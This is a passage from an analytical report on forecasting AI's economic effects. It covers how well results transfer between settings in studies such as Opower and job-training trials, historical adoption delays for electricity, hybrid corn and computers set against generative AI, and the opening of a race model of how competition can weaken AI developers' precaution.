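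This may have contributed to the errors in the BART forecast, which predicted too many bus riders and too few people driving alone. If trains drew more of their passengers from buses than logit allows, the forecast would err in those directions, though McFadden does not give this as the reason.

The size of the new option also matters. In the schooling example, a 20-peso subsidy reduced the cost to a level that other families already faced, so the shape of the curve made no difference. A 50-peso subsidy would reduce it from 80 pesos to 30, which is lower than any family in the example has faced. The normal curve in Todd and Wolpin's simple model, fitted to the two known points, predicts 90 percent attendance. A straight line through the same points fits the data equally well but predicts almost 98 percent.

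Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams make no assumptions about the shape of the curve, so they cannot be used to predict the response at 30 pesos, where overlap fails because there are no data.

Todd and Wolpin reply that anyone who predicts beyond the range of past policies has to assume some functional form, even economists who don't model behavior. They acknowledge that theory doesn't determine the form of parents' preferences, and that they chose theirs partly because it fitted the data. A good fit to the same data is therefore weak evidence for the model, so they tested it against an experiment.

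Earlier tests had given mixed results. In a 1992 study cited by Todd and Wolpin, a model of how workers plan ahead predicted how a firm's older workers would respond to a retirement bonus better than a standard statistical model did. In a 1997 study of young men's careers, a behavioral model forecast white-collar employment better but blue-collar employment worse.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, also use a behavioral model to study PROGRESA, but they fit theirs to families both with and without the subsidy. This allows a peso of subsidy to have a different effect from a peso of a child's wages. They found that the subsidy raised enrollment much more than an equal fall in wages would have. If that is correct, Todd and Wolpin's model should have predicted too small an effect, yet its prediction was about right for girls and too high for boys. The models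 differ in other ways, such as whether parents weigh one child's schooling against another's, so it is hard to say which is right. Todd and Wolpin could not have checked beforehand whether families treat the two kinds of income alike, because no family in their data had received the subsidy.

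## How well transported predictions have matched results

McFadden could check his method against only one railway, and Todd and Wolpin theirs against only one subsidy, so it is hard to tell how much of their accuracy was luck. Researchers can learn more about typical errors when the same program has run in many places. They treat one place as the target, predict its results using only data from the other places, and compare the prediction with the actual results.

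### Job training in four places

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, used four randomized trials of job training for welfare recipients, which began between 1982 and 1985 in San Diego, Baltimore, Arkansas and Virginia. The programs differed considerably. Arkansas spent an average of $118 per trainee, mostly on group job searches, while Baltimore spent $953 and also offered skills training. To ensure overlap between the sites, Hotz and colleagues dropped men, women without children and women with children under six, which left 7,916 women.

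To predict earnings in San Diego, they matched each woman there with the most similar woman from the other three sites, using education, race, marital status, number of children and earnings over the past year. They then corrected for any remaining differences, including local employment and pay. They did this separately for trainees and for the control groups. Nobody in a control group received training from the program, so differences between the programs can't explain a wrong prediction for a control group.

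The predictions were better for women who had held a job in the past year. In San Diego's control group, the error in their predicted first-year earnings was $181, or about 5 percent of their average earnings. For women without a recent job, it was $285, or 28 percent. Hotz and colleagues conclude that they could predict outcomes fairly accurately for the first group but not for the second.

That slightly overstates the accuracy of the predictions. Trainees in Virginia who had recently worked earned $907 more than predicted, and average earnings in that group were about $2,800. In Arkansas, the predicted employment rate for controls who had recently worked was wrong by 39 percentage points, although the study had only 125 women with recent work there, trainees and controls combined.

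Most of the adjustments made surprisingly little difference once the women were grouped by whether they had worked recently. The table shows the absolute errors in predicted first-year earnings for controls without a recent job.

| Target | No further adjustment | Adjusted for personal characteristics | Also adjusted for the local economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | $209 | $178 | $284 |
| Arkansas | $595 | $622 | $678 |
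| Baltimore | $204 | $122 | $523 |
| Virginia | $199 | $201 | $478 |

Adjusting for the local economy made the prediction worse in all four places, probably because the source data covered thousands of women but only a few local economies. Hotz and colleagues point out that with two locations, a researcher can at most fit a straight line relating unemployment to earnings, and cannot check whether the line is right.

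Adding source sites helped. With data from Arkansas alone, the error for San Diego's controls who had worked recently would have been $1,278 instead of $181, presumably because many of them had no close match in Arkansas.

These are all errors in predicted earnings, but a policymaker wants to know the effect of training, which is the difference in earnings between trainees and controls. The error in the predicted effect is therefore the difference between the two groups' errors. For San Diego women without recent work, the predictions were too low by $326 for trainees and $285 for controls, so the predicted effect was only about $41 below the measured effect of $360. For Virginia women with recent work, the predictions were too low by $907 for trainees and $130 for controls, so the predicted effect was $777 below the measured effect of $160. The samples are small enough that chance could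 account for much of this, but predicting people's earnings well is not the same as predicting a program's effect well.

It is also hard to say why a prediction failed. In an earlier version of their paper, Hotz and colleagues thought that differences in the services offered were the likely cause, but in the published version they conclude that these differences mattered little.

### Home energy reports

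The company Opower mails households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, 58 American electric utilities had tested these letters in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) asked how well the first ten trials would have predicted the next 101.

Conditions for this kind of prediction are rarely this good. The first ten trials involved 508,000 households across the country, the letters were nearly the same everywhere, and Allcott had data on each household's income, heating, house size and electricity use relative to its neighbors. He also adjusted for how often the utilities sent letters.

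In the first ten trials, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7 percent. In the later ones, the average reduction was 1.26 percent, so the early figure would have overstated it by about 0.4 percentage points. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones left an error of 0.41 points. Regression gave a prediction 0.66 points too high, more than 50 percent above the true effect. For a nationwide program, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

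The regression did worse than no adjustment because it correctly adjusted for a difference that turned out to be misleading. Homes with electric heating save more, and they made up 36 percent of households in the later sites but only 12 percent in the early ones. This raised the prediction by about a quarter of a point, while the actual effect was lower. When Allcott predicted the effect at each later site separately, the predictions had no positive correlation with the results.

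The early sites were unusual in ways that the household data did not capture:

- Utilities in wealthier and more environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more to the letters.
- Many utilities began with customers who used a lot of electricity and had more to save. When a utility started another trial, the effect was on average 0.09 points smaller than in its previous one.
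- For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they were less engaged with the company.

Only the second of these involved deliberately choosing people who would respond well. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten customers, and neither they nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best. Early results can therefore mislead a forecaster even if nobody has tried to make them look good.

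Effects had already shrunk by Opower's first ten trials. They were three to six times as large in the academic experiment that inspired the program, in which researchers hung comparisons with neighbors' energy use on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb.

Medical trials can have the same problem. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Both admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled. A later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals that had not taken part in the trials, where drugs might have been the better treatment for some patients.

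Forecasters can't just reduce early results by a standard amount, because early sites can also understate an effect. An organization that is keen to try new programs may already run several similar ones, which leaves less for the next program to achieve. Even in Allcott's data, the direction of the error depends on the comparison. For-profit ownership was less common among the first ten utilities than among those that joined later, but by 2013 it was more common among Opower's customers than among American utilities as a whole. Taken alone, this factor made the first ten trials overstate the effect at later sites, and made all 111 trials slightly understate the effect for the country.

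More trials do not necessarily solve the problem. Allcott found that adjusting for the characteristics of utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. Choosing even a modest number of sites at random would have worked better than using the ones that volunteered first, but historians of technology cannot choose their cases at random.

### How error grows with distance

Allcott's sites were all in one country. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, examined a much wider range of places using a natural experiment. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so couples whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Since a child's sex is largely a matter of chance, comparing these couples with others shows the effect of having two boys or two girls.

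Dehejia and colleagues estimated this effect, and the effect on whether the mother worked, in 166 censuses from 61 countries, going back to 1960. The effect on having more children was larger in richer countries and where more women had finished secondary school, and it was close to zero in parts of sub-Saharan Africa.

They then used each census to predict the effect in every other, which made about 28,000 pairs. The average error was close to zero when women in the two places had similar levels of education, and it grew as the difference in education increased. Predictions that are too high and too low can cancel out in an average, so a single prediction between two similar countries could still be wrong. Education may also be a proxy for something else, such as income, because countries with more educated women tend to be richer.

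Accounting for characteristics of the country reduced the errors more than accounting for characteristics of the individual women did. Dehejia and colleagues suggest that a characteristic such as age means different things in different places, so a 35-year-old woman in a poor country may not respond like one in a rich country.

Bisbee, Dehejia and colleagues (2017), in *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation*, got a similar result when they used 139 censuses to predict how having another child affects whether a mother works. The predictions were reasonably good with enough source data, but their accuracy depended on how similar the source and target were.

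The natural experiment is not perfectly random, because parents in some countries use selective abortion to choose their children's sex. Dehejia and colleagues could also distinguish only about a tenth of the effects on mothers' work from zero, so small errors there are weak evidence that the predictions are good.

Still, the findings help explain why adjusting for the local economy failed in the job-training study. Differences between places may matter more than differences between people, but each place supplies only one value of a characteristic such as national income. Dehejia and colleagues had well over a hundred places to learn from when estimating how such characteristics change the effect. Hotz and colleagues had four, and a forecaster who compares steam, electricity and computers has only three.

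### Who runs the program

A program can also change when another organization takes it over. Kenyan schools have used extra teachers on short-term contracts to improve children's test scores. In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold and colleagues (2013) tested such a program with a charity running it in some schools and the government running it in others. Test scores rose in the charity's schools but not in the government's. Because the researchers assigned schools at random, differences between the pupils are an unlikely explanation, and reweighting the results to account for such differences would not have predicted the failure.

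A selection diagram would show this as a node at test scores, but a researcher would know to add it only if she suspected that the organization mattered. She would not have learned that from an earlier trial run entirely by a charity, since every school in it had the same kind of organization.

The Kenyan result may be part of a wider pattern. According to Dehejia and colleagues, the economist Eva Vivalt (2014) compared evaluations of many development programs and found that those run by governments tended to do worse than those run by nongovernmental organizations. But knowing who ran a program, its region, its type and the outcome measured helped only modestly to predict its effect. A forecaster who had learned from Kenya to consider who ran a program would still have made large errors.

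### Do measured differences reveal the unmeasured ones?

If adjustment leaves a large error, a researcher would still like to know how large it might be. One idea is to estimate the unobserved differences between two places from the observed ones, since places that differ greatly in income and education probably also differ greatly in other ways.

The home energy trials are discouraging. Adjusting for measured characteristics in the regression raised the prediction by about a quarter of a point, but the true effect was 0.66 points below the adjusted prediction. A crude version of the comparison with recorded variables that Asiaee and colleagues propose would have allowed for a further change of a quarter of a point in either direction, and the true effect would still have been well outside that range. Allcott concludes that one could not have inferred even the direction of the error from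 the household data.

When he added data on the utilities themselves, such as their ownership and how environmentalist their customers were, he could account for just under a third of the decline in effects between earlier and later sites. He could identify these characteristics because he had results from all 111 trials. Someone forecasting after the first ten would have had to guess which characteristics mattered.

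Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Beyond Reweighting*, after studying psychology experiments that many laboratories had repeated. As in Allcott's study, reweighting by participants' measured characteristics explained little of the difference in results between laboratories. But on a common scale, the unmeasured differences were often no larger than the measured ones. A researcher could therefore use the measured differences to decide how wide a range to report, even though they would not help correct the estimate.

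The two findings are compatible. The laboratories were repeating a fixed experiment and had little reason to base their decision to join on how likely their participants were to respond. Utilities signed up for reasons connected to how well the letters would work. The size of the visible differences is probably a better guide when places differ more or less haphazardly than when something connected to the effect determines which places supply the evidence.

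Simulations can make adjustment look better than it is because their designers decide what is unmeasured. In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) simulated an experiment on whether AI helps developers find defects in code. Inexperienced developers benefited more from AI and were also more likely to take part, so the unadjusted result greatly exaggerated the average benefit. Adjusting for experience brought the estimates close to the true figure, although weighting gave much less stable estimates than regression.

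In this simulation, experience was the only characteristic that changed how much AI helped, and the researchers had measured it. Frattini and colleagues know of no software engineering study that has applied these methods to a real experiment. Allcott applied the same general methods to real households, and the predictions were much less successful.

### From similar programs to new technologies

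Nearly all these studies involve modest differences between settings. Opower sent almost the same letter to every household, and the job-training programs served women with similar needs in one country during one decade. Even the censuses, which span much of the world, concern a single choice that families everywhere face. When evidence from electric motors is used to forecast the effects of advanced AI, the technology, the users and the period all differ. The errors in such a forecast are therefore likely to be larger than those reported in this section, although an individual forecast may do better by luck.

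Very few of these tests use earlier evidence to predict later results, as forecasting does. Allcott's comes closest. His first ten trials all began before December 2009, and the 46 that started after January 2012 had an average effect of 1.05 percent. Someone who assumed the early results would still hold about three years later would have predicted an effect about 60 percent too large. Much of this difference probably reflects who joined later, not a change in how any given household responded. But forecasting what a technology will do once most firms have adopted it involves the same difficulty, because the early evidence comes from the firms that adopted first.

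Selection also affects which technologies people study. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples because they transformed the economy. Technologies that seemed equally promising but had little effect are rarely included. Estimates of how long a new technology takes to transform the economy are therefore based mostly on technologies that eventually did.

One could argue that a forecaster should put less weight on history and more on what AI systems are doing in firms today. That evidence would be much closer to the target, but it would rarely come from experiments. Researchers disagree about which matters more. In Allcott's data, trial results from other sites predicted a site's effect more accurately than a nonexperimental estimate from the site itself. Dehejia and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur that argues the opposite for class sizes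 and private schooling, where local conditions seem to matter more. The better choice depends on whether applying results from one place to another causes larger errors than lacking an experiment does. Advanced AI is so different from earlier technologies that applying historical results to it could easily cause the larger errors.

Predictions that an effect will exist have been more accurate than predictions of its size. The letters reduced electricity use in all 111 energy trials, but the estimated reductions ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 percent. Even a prediction that an effect will exist can fail when the people and organizations that make a program work are replaced, as happened with the Kenyan teachers.

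## Adoption delays: does the mechanism that slowed electricity and computers hold for AI?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, yet in August 2024 generative AI accounted for at most 3.5 percent of American working hours. People cite the first figure to show that AI is spreading at record speed and the second to show that it is spreading slowly. Both claims can be right, because the number of users measures access and the share of working hours measures use. Firms can also use a technology heavily without reorganizing their work around it, or reorganize without producing more, so claims about access, use, reorganization and output each need their own evidence.

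### Electric motors and the factory floor

Before electricity, a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel that turned long overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so owners crowded the machines around the shafts, often in buildings of several stories. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's 1990 paper on the dynamo, this brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. Factories gained much more when each machine got its own small motor. Without the heavy shafts, they could occupy light, single-story buildings, and managers could arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.

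*The Dynamo & the Computer*, another summary of the same paper, puts the delay at about forty years, from the first central power station in 1881 to the productivity gains of the 1920s. Productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points faster in that decade than in the one before. Growth rose most in the industries that had installed the most electric motors, and this pattern statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration.

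Historians know the steps of this mechanism fairly well but are less sure how much of the gain or the delay it explains. Industries that were growing anyway may have bought more motors. The redesigned factory also spread only once power was cheap, old buildings had worn out and a construction boom was under way. Owners therefore spent some of those forty years waiting for cheap power, and nobody knows how much shorter the delay would have been if they had known from the start how to lay out an electric factory.

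A delay can also appear in national statistics even if no firm is slow to reorganize. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) describes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that Britain gained little from steam until after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. If such industries make up 3 percent of an economy and their productivity rises by 10 percent in a year, that adds only 0.3 percent to national productivity. According to the article, the full benefits of steam also required moving workers into factories, so slow reorganization and the small size of these industries may each explain part of the delay.

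### Hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957) studied a technology that required very little reorganization. American farmers began to plant hybrid corn, which yields more than ordinary varieties, on a large scale in the 1930s. Farmers in Iowa went from planting it on 10 percent of their corn land to planting it on 90 percent in about four years. Farmers in much of the South started later and took longer. Griliches described adoption in each area with an S-shaped curve:

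share of corn land at time t = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here K is the share at which adoption levels off, b is the speed of adoption, and a determines when it starts. Adoption takes about 4.4/b years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, which is four years when b is 1.1 and eight years when b is 0.55.

The starting date depended largely on the seed companies. A hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop varieties for each region, starting where they expected to sell the most seed. The speed and the final level depended more on the farmers, who switched faster where hybrids added more to their profits.

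This causal claim is better supported than the one about motors, because Griliches could compare many areas that adopted the same technology. But he did not run an experiment, and areas where hybrids were more profitable may have differed in other ways. Sociologists who studied the same farmers gave more weight to the influence of neighbors. A farmer could also try the seed on a few acres first, which a factory owner could not do with a new building.

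### Adoption lags and the productivity J-curve

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn usually had to infer the adoption date from the shape of the later usage curve, so their estimates depend on their economic model.

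The evidence that these lags shortened is reasonably secure, but it does not explain why they did. The lags also measure only how soon a technology first reaches a country. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Faster access is therefore weak evidence that intensive use will follow quickly.

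Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) explained how reorganization can make productivity appear to fall before it rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm produces $100 of goods an hour, then assigns 5 percent of its staff's time to working out new procedures. Measured output falls to $95 for the same hours of work, because the statistics don't count the new procedures as a valuable investment. If the procedures later raise output to $110, the statistics show a sudden improvement but not the investment that produced it.

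They estimated that the official level of American productivity was about 16 percent too low by the end of 2017 because it left out investment that accompanied computers and software. They could not observe this investment, so they inferred it from firms' stock market valuations. If investors were paying for something else, such as good management, the estimate is too high.

A forecaster can easily misuse the J-curve, because a useless technology would also produce disappointing productivity figures. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau found that growth was lower after electricity and information technology arrived than in the decades just before. The J-curve could explain both slowdowns, but so could many other causes.

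The better evidence that reorganization causes delay comes from comparing how long adoption took in different uses. *Engines of Power* (2021) notes that computers and hearing aids contained semiconductors within a decade of the transistor's introduction, while the telecommunications industry took much longer, even though the hope of improving telecommunications had inspired much of the research. Iowa's farmers needed only a few years to switch to a seed that fitted their existing methods. These few well-known cases are not a systematic sample, but they suggest that delays are longer when a technology has to fit into a large existing system.

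### The argument that AI will take decades

Narayanan and his fellow Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from 2025. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. AI changes the economy when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
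2. Between a new capability and its effects, developers have to build products, individuals have to start using them, and organizations have to adapt.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, products are less reliable than demonstrations, users need time to learn, and organizations and laws change slowly.
4. Developers need feedback from real use to improve their products, so slow adoption also slows the earlier stages.
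5. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so making the system more capable will not remove them.
6. The effects will therefore take decades, even if capabilities improve quickly.

The fourth premise relies heavily on the example of self-driving cars. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies had to test them on real roads and could expand the tests only as fast as safety allowed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. A system that learned as efficiently would need far less feedback. The objection is fair as far as learning to drive is concerned, but a company might still need millions of miles of testing to show regulators that its cars rarely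 crash.

The whole argument depends on the fifth premise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious. Better technology has been available for decades, so a further improvement might not help.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to show how slowly people take up new capabilities. Almost a year after the models were released, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select the model automatically. Users no longer had to choose a model themselves, so at least part of the delay came from the product's design rather than from the time people need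 to change their habits.

Even if the first five premises are true, the claim that the delay will last decades still rests on historical evidence. *AGI is not a milestone*, another essay by the pair, says that electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread through society, and predicts that AI will too. But some of the obstacles that slowed those earlier technologies are now gone.

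### AI over existing networks, and AI that helps with its own adoption

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Appel, McCrory and colleagues, who work for the AI company Anthropic, argue that one obstacle to adoption has largely disappeared. AI has spread quickly, they say, partly because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking. Electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after it reached cities. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) notes that most American homes had no electricity until about four decades after Edison demonstrated his light bulb.

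This is a strong reply about access. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users almost instantly, but think this has probably made adoption only slightly faster. Appel and colleagues also found an obstacle that existing networks do not remove. A model needs information about a firm to do complex work for it, and some firms may have to modernize their data and reorganize before they can supply that information. Anthropic sells AI to businesses and has an interest in making adoption look easy, so this admission is more persuasive than its remarks about record speed. The corn breeders faced a similar problem, since they had a method that worked but still had to adapt the seed to each region.

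The other main reply is that AI could do some of the adjusting. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply new technologies, and that AI might now do this itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which highly capable systems learn on the job, adapt to each organization and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 essay on the dispute, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas employers used to restructure jobs to suit new technologies.

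If this is right, the fifth premise is false for part of the delay. Suppose a firm needs five years to reorganize, with two spent on planning, one on training staff and two on getting managers, workers and customers to agree. If AI cuts planning and training to a tenth of the time, the total falls to 2.3 years. Even if planning and training took no time, the firm would still need two years. Nobody has measured these shares, and they must differ greatly between a software company and a hospital.

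AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace, not cautious organizations. A new firm can also design its work around AI from the start, with no old procedures to replace and nobody to persuade. This fits Damron's explanation of why established factories gained less from electricity.

But new firms need time to grow. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) examines how American employment shifted between firms as computers spread. By 1998, firms that first hired someone in 1978 or later had 42 percent of all payroll jobs, and the rest were still at older firms. Many of the new firms had nothing to do with computers, so the figure measures normal turnover more than the advantage of a new technology. A firm run largely by AI might also grow without hiring many people, in which case payroll would understate its importance.

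AI Futures Project expects the organizations that matter most to be AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories can adopt their own systems with few obstacles, which could speed up AI research. That would weaken the first premise, but hospitals would reorganize sooner only if the improved systems could help them.

### Four technologies on one clock

Comparisons of adoption speed depend on the starting date chosen for each technology. Esposito and Zhang use the date of what they consider the first usable product: the power line from Niagara in 1896, the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995 and the language model GPT-2 in 2019. The table shows how many employed Americans used the three most recent technologies at work.

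| Technology | First product | Share of workers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1977 | 25% in year 7, 46% in year 16, 56% in year 26 |
| Internet | 1995 | 16% in year 2, 26% in year 5, 42% in year 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% in year 5, 45% in year 7 |

Measured from this starting point, AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and much faster than computers. But few workers could have made much use of GPT-2, which produced fluent but unreliable text. Counting instead from the products that Esposito and Zhang say set the mass standard, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022, computers took 12 years to reach about 45 percent of workers and AI took about three and a half. The starting point matters even more for electricity, which reached its halfway point in factories around 1920, 24 years after Niagara but almost 40 after the first central power stations.

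AI has spread at least as quickly at home. Between 39 and 45 percent of adults were using generative AI in its fifth and sixth years. Internet access reached that share of households in its fifth year, personal computers in their 22nd and electric service in its 26th. People can use a chatbot without buying a machine or waiting for an electric company to connect their home, so easier access explains most of this difference.

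A smaller share of firms than of workers has adopted AI. In a survey by the US Census Bureau, 3.7 percent of businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent did in October 2025. In November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share was 17 percent. It reached 24 percent by October 2026. Much of the jump from 10 to 17 percent probably came from the new wording, so the rise from 3.7 to 24 percent in about three years probably overstates how fast adoption grew.

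### How much people use it

All these surveys count a person or firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that uses it all day. Esposito and Zhang also report that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after Niagara, but that figure measures how much of the work the motors did. The closest equivalent for AI is its share of working hours, which was well below a tenth in August 2024, more than five years after GPT-2. The share has probably risen since, as more people use AI and the tools do more. Still, measured by how much people use it, AI may not have spread faster than electric motors did.

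AI Futures Project objects that the time people spend using a technology is a poor measure of its importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The objection becomes stronger as AI does longer tasks alone, because a person can give a system one minute of instruction and leave it to work for hours. Among businesses that connect Anthropic's models directly to their own software, 77 percent of uses followed what Appel and colleagues call automation patterns, in which the model completes a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half among people using the company's chatbot. A survey of employees' hours would miss much of the work that businesses automate this way.

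Doctors' use of AI can support opposite conclusions. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between these results suggests that the surveys asked different questions or reached different kinds of doctors. Neither result shows whether any hospital has changed how it treats patients.

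The figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months is even weaker evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million, and that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

### From reorganization to output

There is much less evidence on reorganization. Esposito and Zhang treat the rise in private American AI investment, from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, as a sign that complementary investment is growing quickly. But that money goes largely to companies that develop AI. Factory owners who moved to single-story buildings paid to change their own businesses. The corresponding figure for AI would be what its users spend on new procedures, better records and training.

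OpenAI's work for its customers is more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor report that its engineers have worked with the equipment maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit AI into tasks such as recommending pesticides. This suggests that in 2025 the systems could not yet do most of the fitting themselves. It also shows that developers are willing to pay for some of the adjustment, which should shorten the delay for customers large enough to justify the expense.

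Faster work on one task may add little to output. Suppose a software release takes 30 hours of coding and 70 hours of design, review and testing. If AI cuts the coding to 10 hours, the release takes 80 hours instead of 100, so the team can produce 25 percent more releases even though it writes code three times as fast. If every release has to wait for one overworked reviewer, the team may not produce any more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find this pattern. Earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, and regulation or other outside constraints slow the rest.

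Quoted figures for AI's effect on output are sometimes calculated from how much people use it. Narayanan gives the gain in American labor productivity from generative AI as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These numbers are a quarter of the share of working hours in which people used it, 0.5 to 3.5 percent. They are what the gain would be if AI saved a quarter of that time, and nobody observed a corresponding increase in output.

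Employment data are more direct but hard to interpret. Esposito and Zhang found no clear relationship between an industry's exposure to AI and its job gains or losses from late 2022 to early 2026. They also modeled the effects of a large improvement in AI. In the model, paid hours fell by 4.6 percent if the improvement arrived all at once, but never by more than about 0.2 percent if it was spread over seven years. The employment data contain no sudden drop. They cannot distinguish the gradual case from one in which AI has no effect on employment, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge.

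Studies of AI's effects on workers reach different results for different groups. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI, and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and others found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to others. Both findings may be right, since firms could be hiring fewer beginners without laying off experienced staff. Neither study measures output, which can rise even if the number of workers stays the same.

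As of October 2026, there is strong evidence that access to AI spread rapidly and good evidence that its use is widespread. There is little evidence that firms have reorganized around it or that it has raised output, and what there is looks more like a slow start than a sudden change. But this evidence comes from systems that still need people to fit them into a firm, so it is weak evidence about systems that might not.

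### Which obstacles still apply

The first of the four questions about a proposed mechanism is what evidence shows that it operated in the past. For electric motors, the evidence of the intermediate steps is good, since factory owners gained little while they kept the old shafts and gained more after they rebuilt. The J-curve explains why statistics might miss those steps, but it is not separate evidence that they occurred.

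The second and third questions are which conditions the mechanism needed and whether the target has them. This mechanism produces delay, so its support factors are the obstacles that kept firms from benefiting sooner. The ratings below are inferences from the evidence above, and no source proposes them as a list.

| Obstacle | AI tools in 2026 | AI that can do most cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Missing networks | Mostly gone | Mostly gone, though computing power could be scarce |
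| Old equipment too valuable to scrap | Weak for buildings, present for old software and records | In doubt, since AI could convert much of the software and records |
| Staff who need training | Present but weaker than before | Probably weak |
| Managers who must plan new ways of working | Present | In doubt |
| People who must agree to the changes | Present | Probably present wherever people keep the right to refuse |
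| Laws and liability | Present | Depends on how institutions respond |

For AI tools like those of 2026, enough of the old obstacles remain that a forecaster should expect years to pass between adoption and large gains. The forty years that factories took with electricity are a poor guide to how many, because some of that time was spent waiting for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out. More advanced systems are most likely to weaken the obstacle that historians stress most, which is working out how to reorganize. The need for agreement is the obstacle most likely to remain, but it constrains established organizations more than new ones.

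The fourth question is what early observation would reveal a missing support factor. One candidate is the number of hours people spend fitting an AI system into a firm before it does useful work. If AI can take over the adjustment, those hours should fall sharply from one generation of models to the next, well before national productivity changes. A forecaster could decide in advance to give up the decades-long estimate if the hours halved within two years at firms of the same size in the same industry, and to put more weight on Narayanan and Kapoor's fifth premise if the hours barely changed while the models improved greatly. The firms have to be comparable because, as with Opower's utilities, later adopters may differ from the first ones. If later adopters have messier records and less interest in AI, average hours could stay the same even while the systems get much better at handling the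 adjustment.

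## Incentives: does competition weaken precaution in AI as it did in earlier races?

Many people expect competition to make AI developers take too little care when building their systems. The first company with a very capable system would earn far more than the second, and a careful company is more likely to come second because testing and securing a system take time. If the system does damage, people outside the company bear part of it. Each company therefore takes less precaution than all of them would choose if they decided together.

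Competition gives a company little reason to neglect precaution if coming second is almost as profitable as winning, or if precaution takes no time. But the best-known model of an AI race suggests that a company may neglect precaution even if it would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone else.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

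A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Winning depends mostly on skill when μ is large and mostly on cutting corners when μ is small.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

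s = μ / (en)

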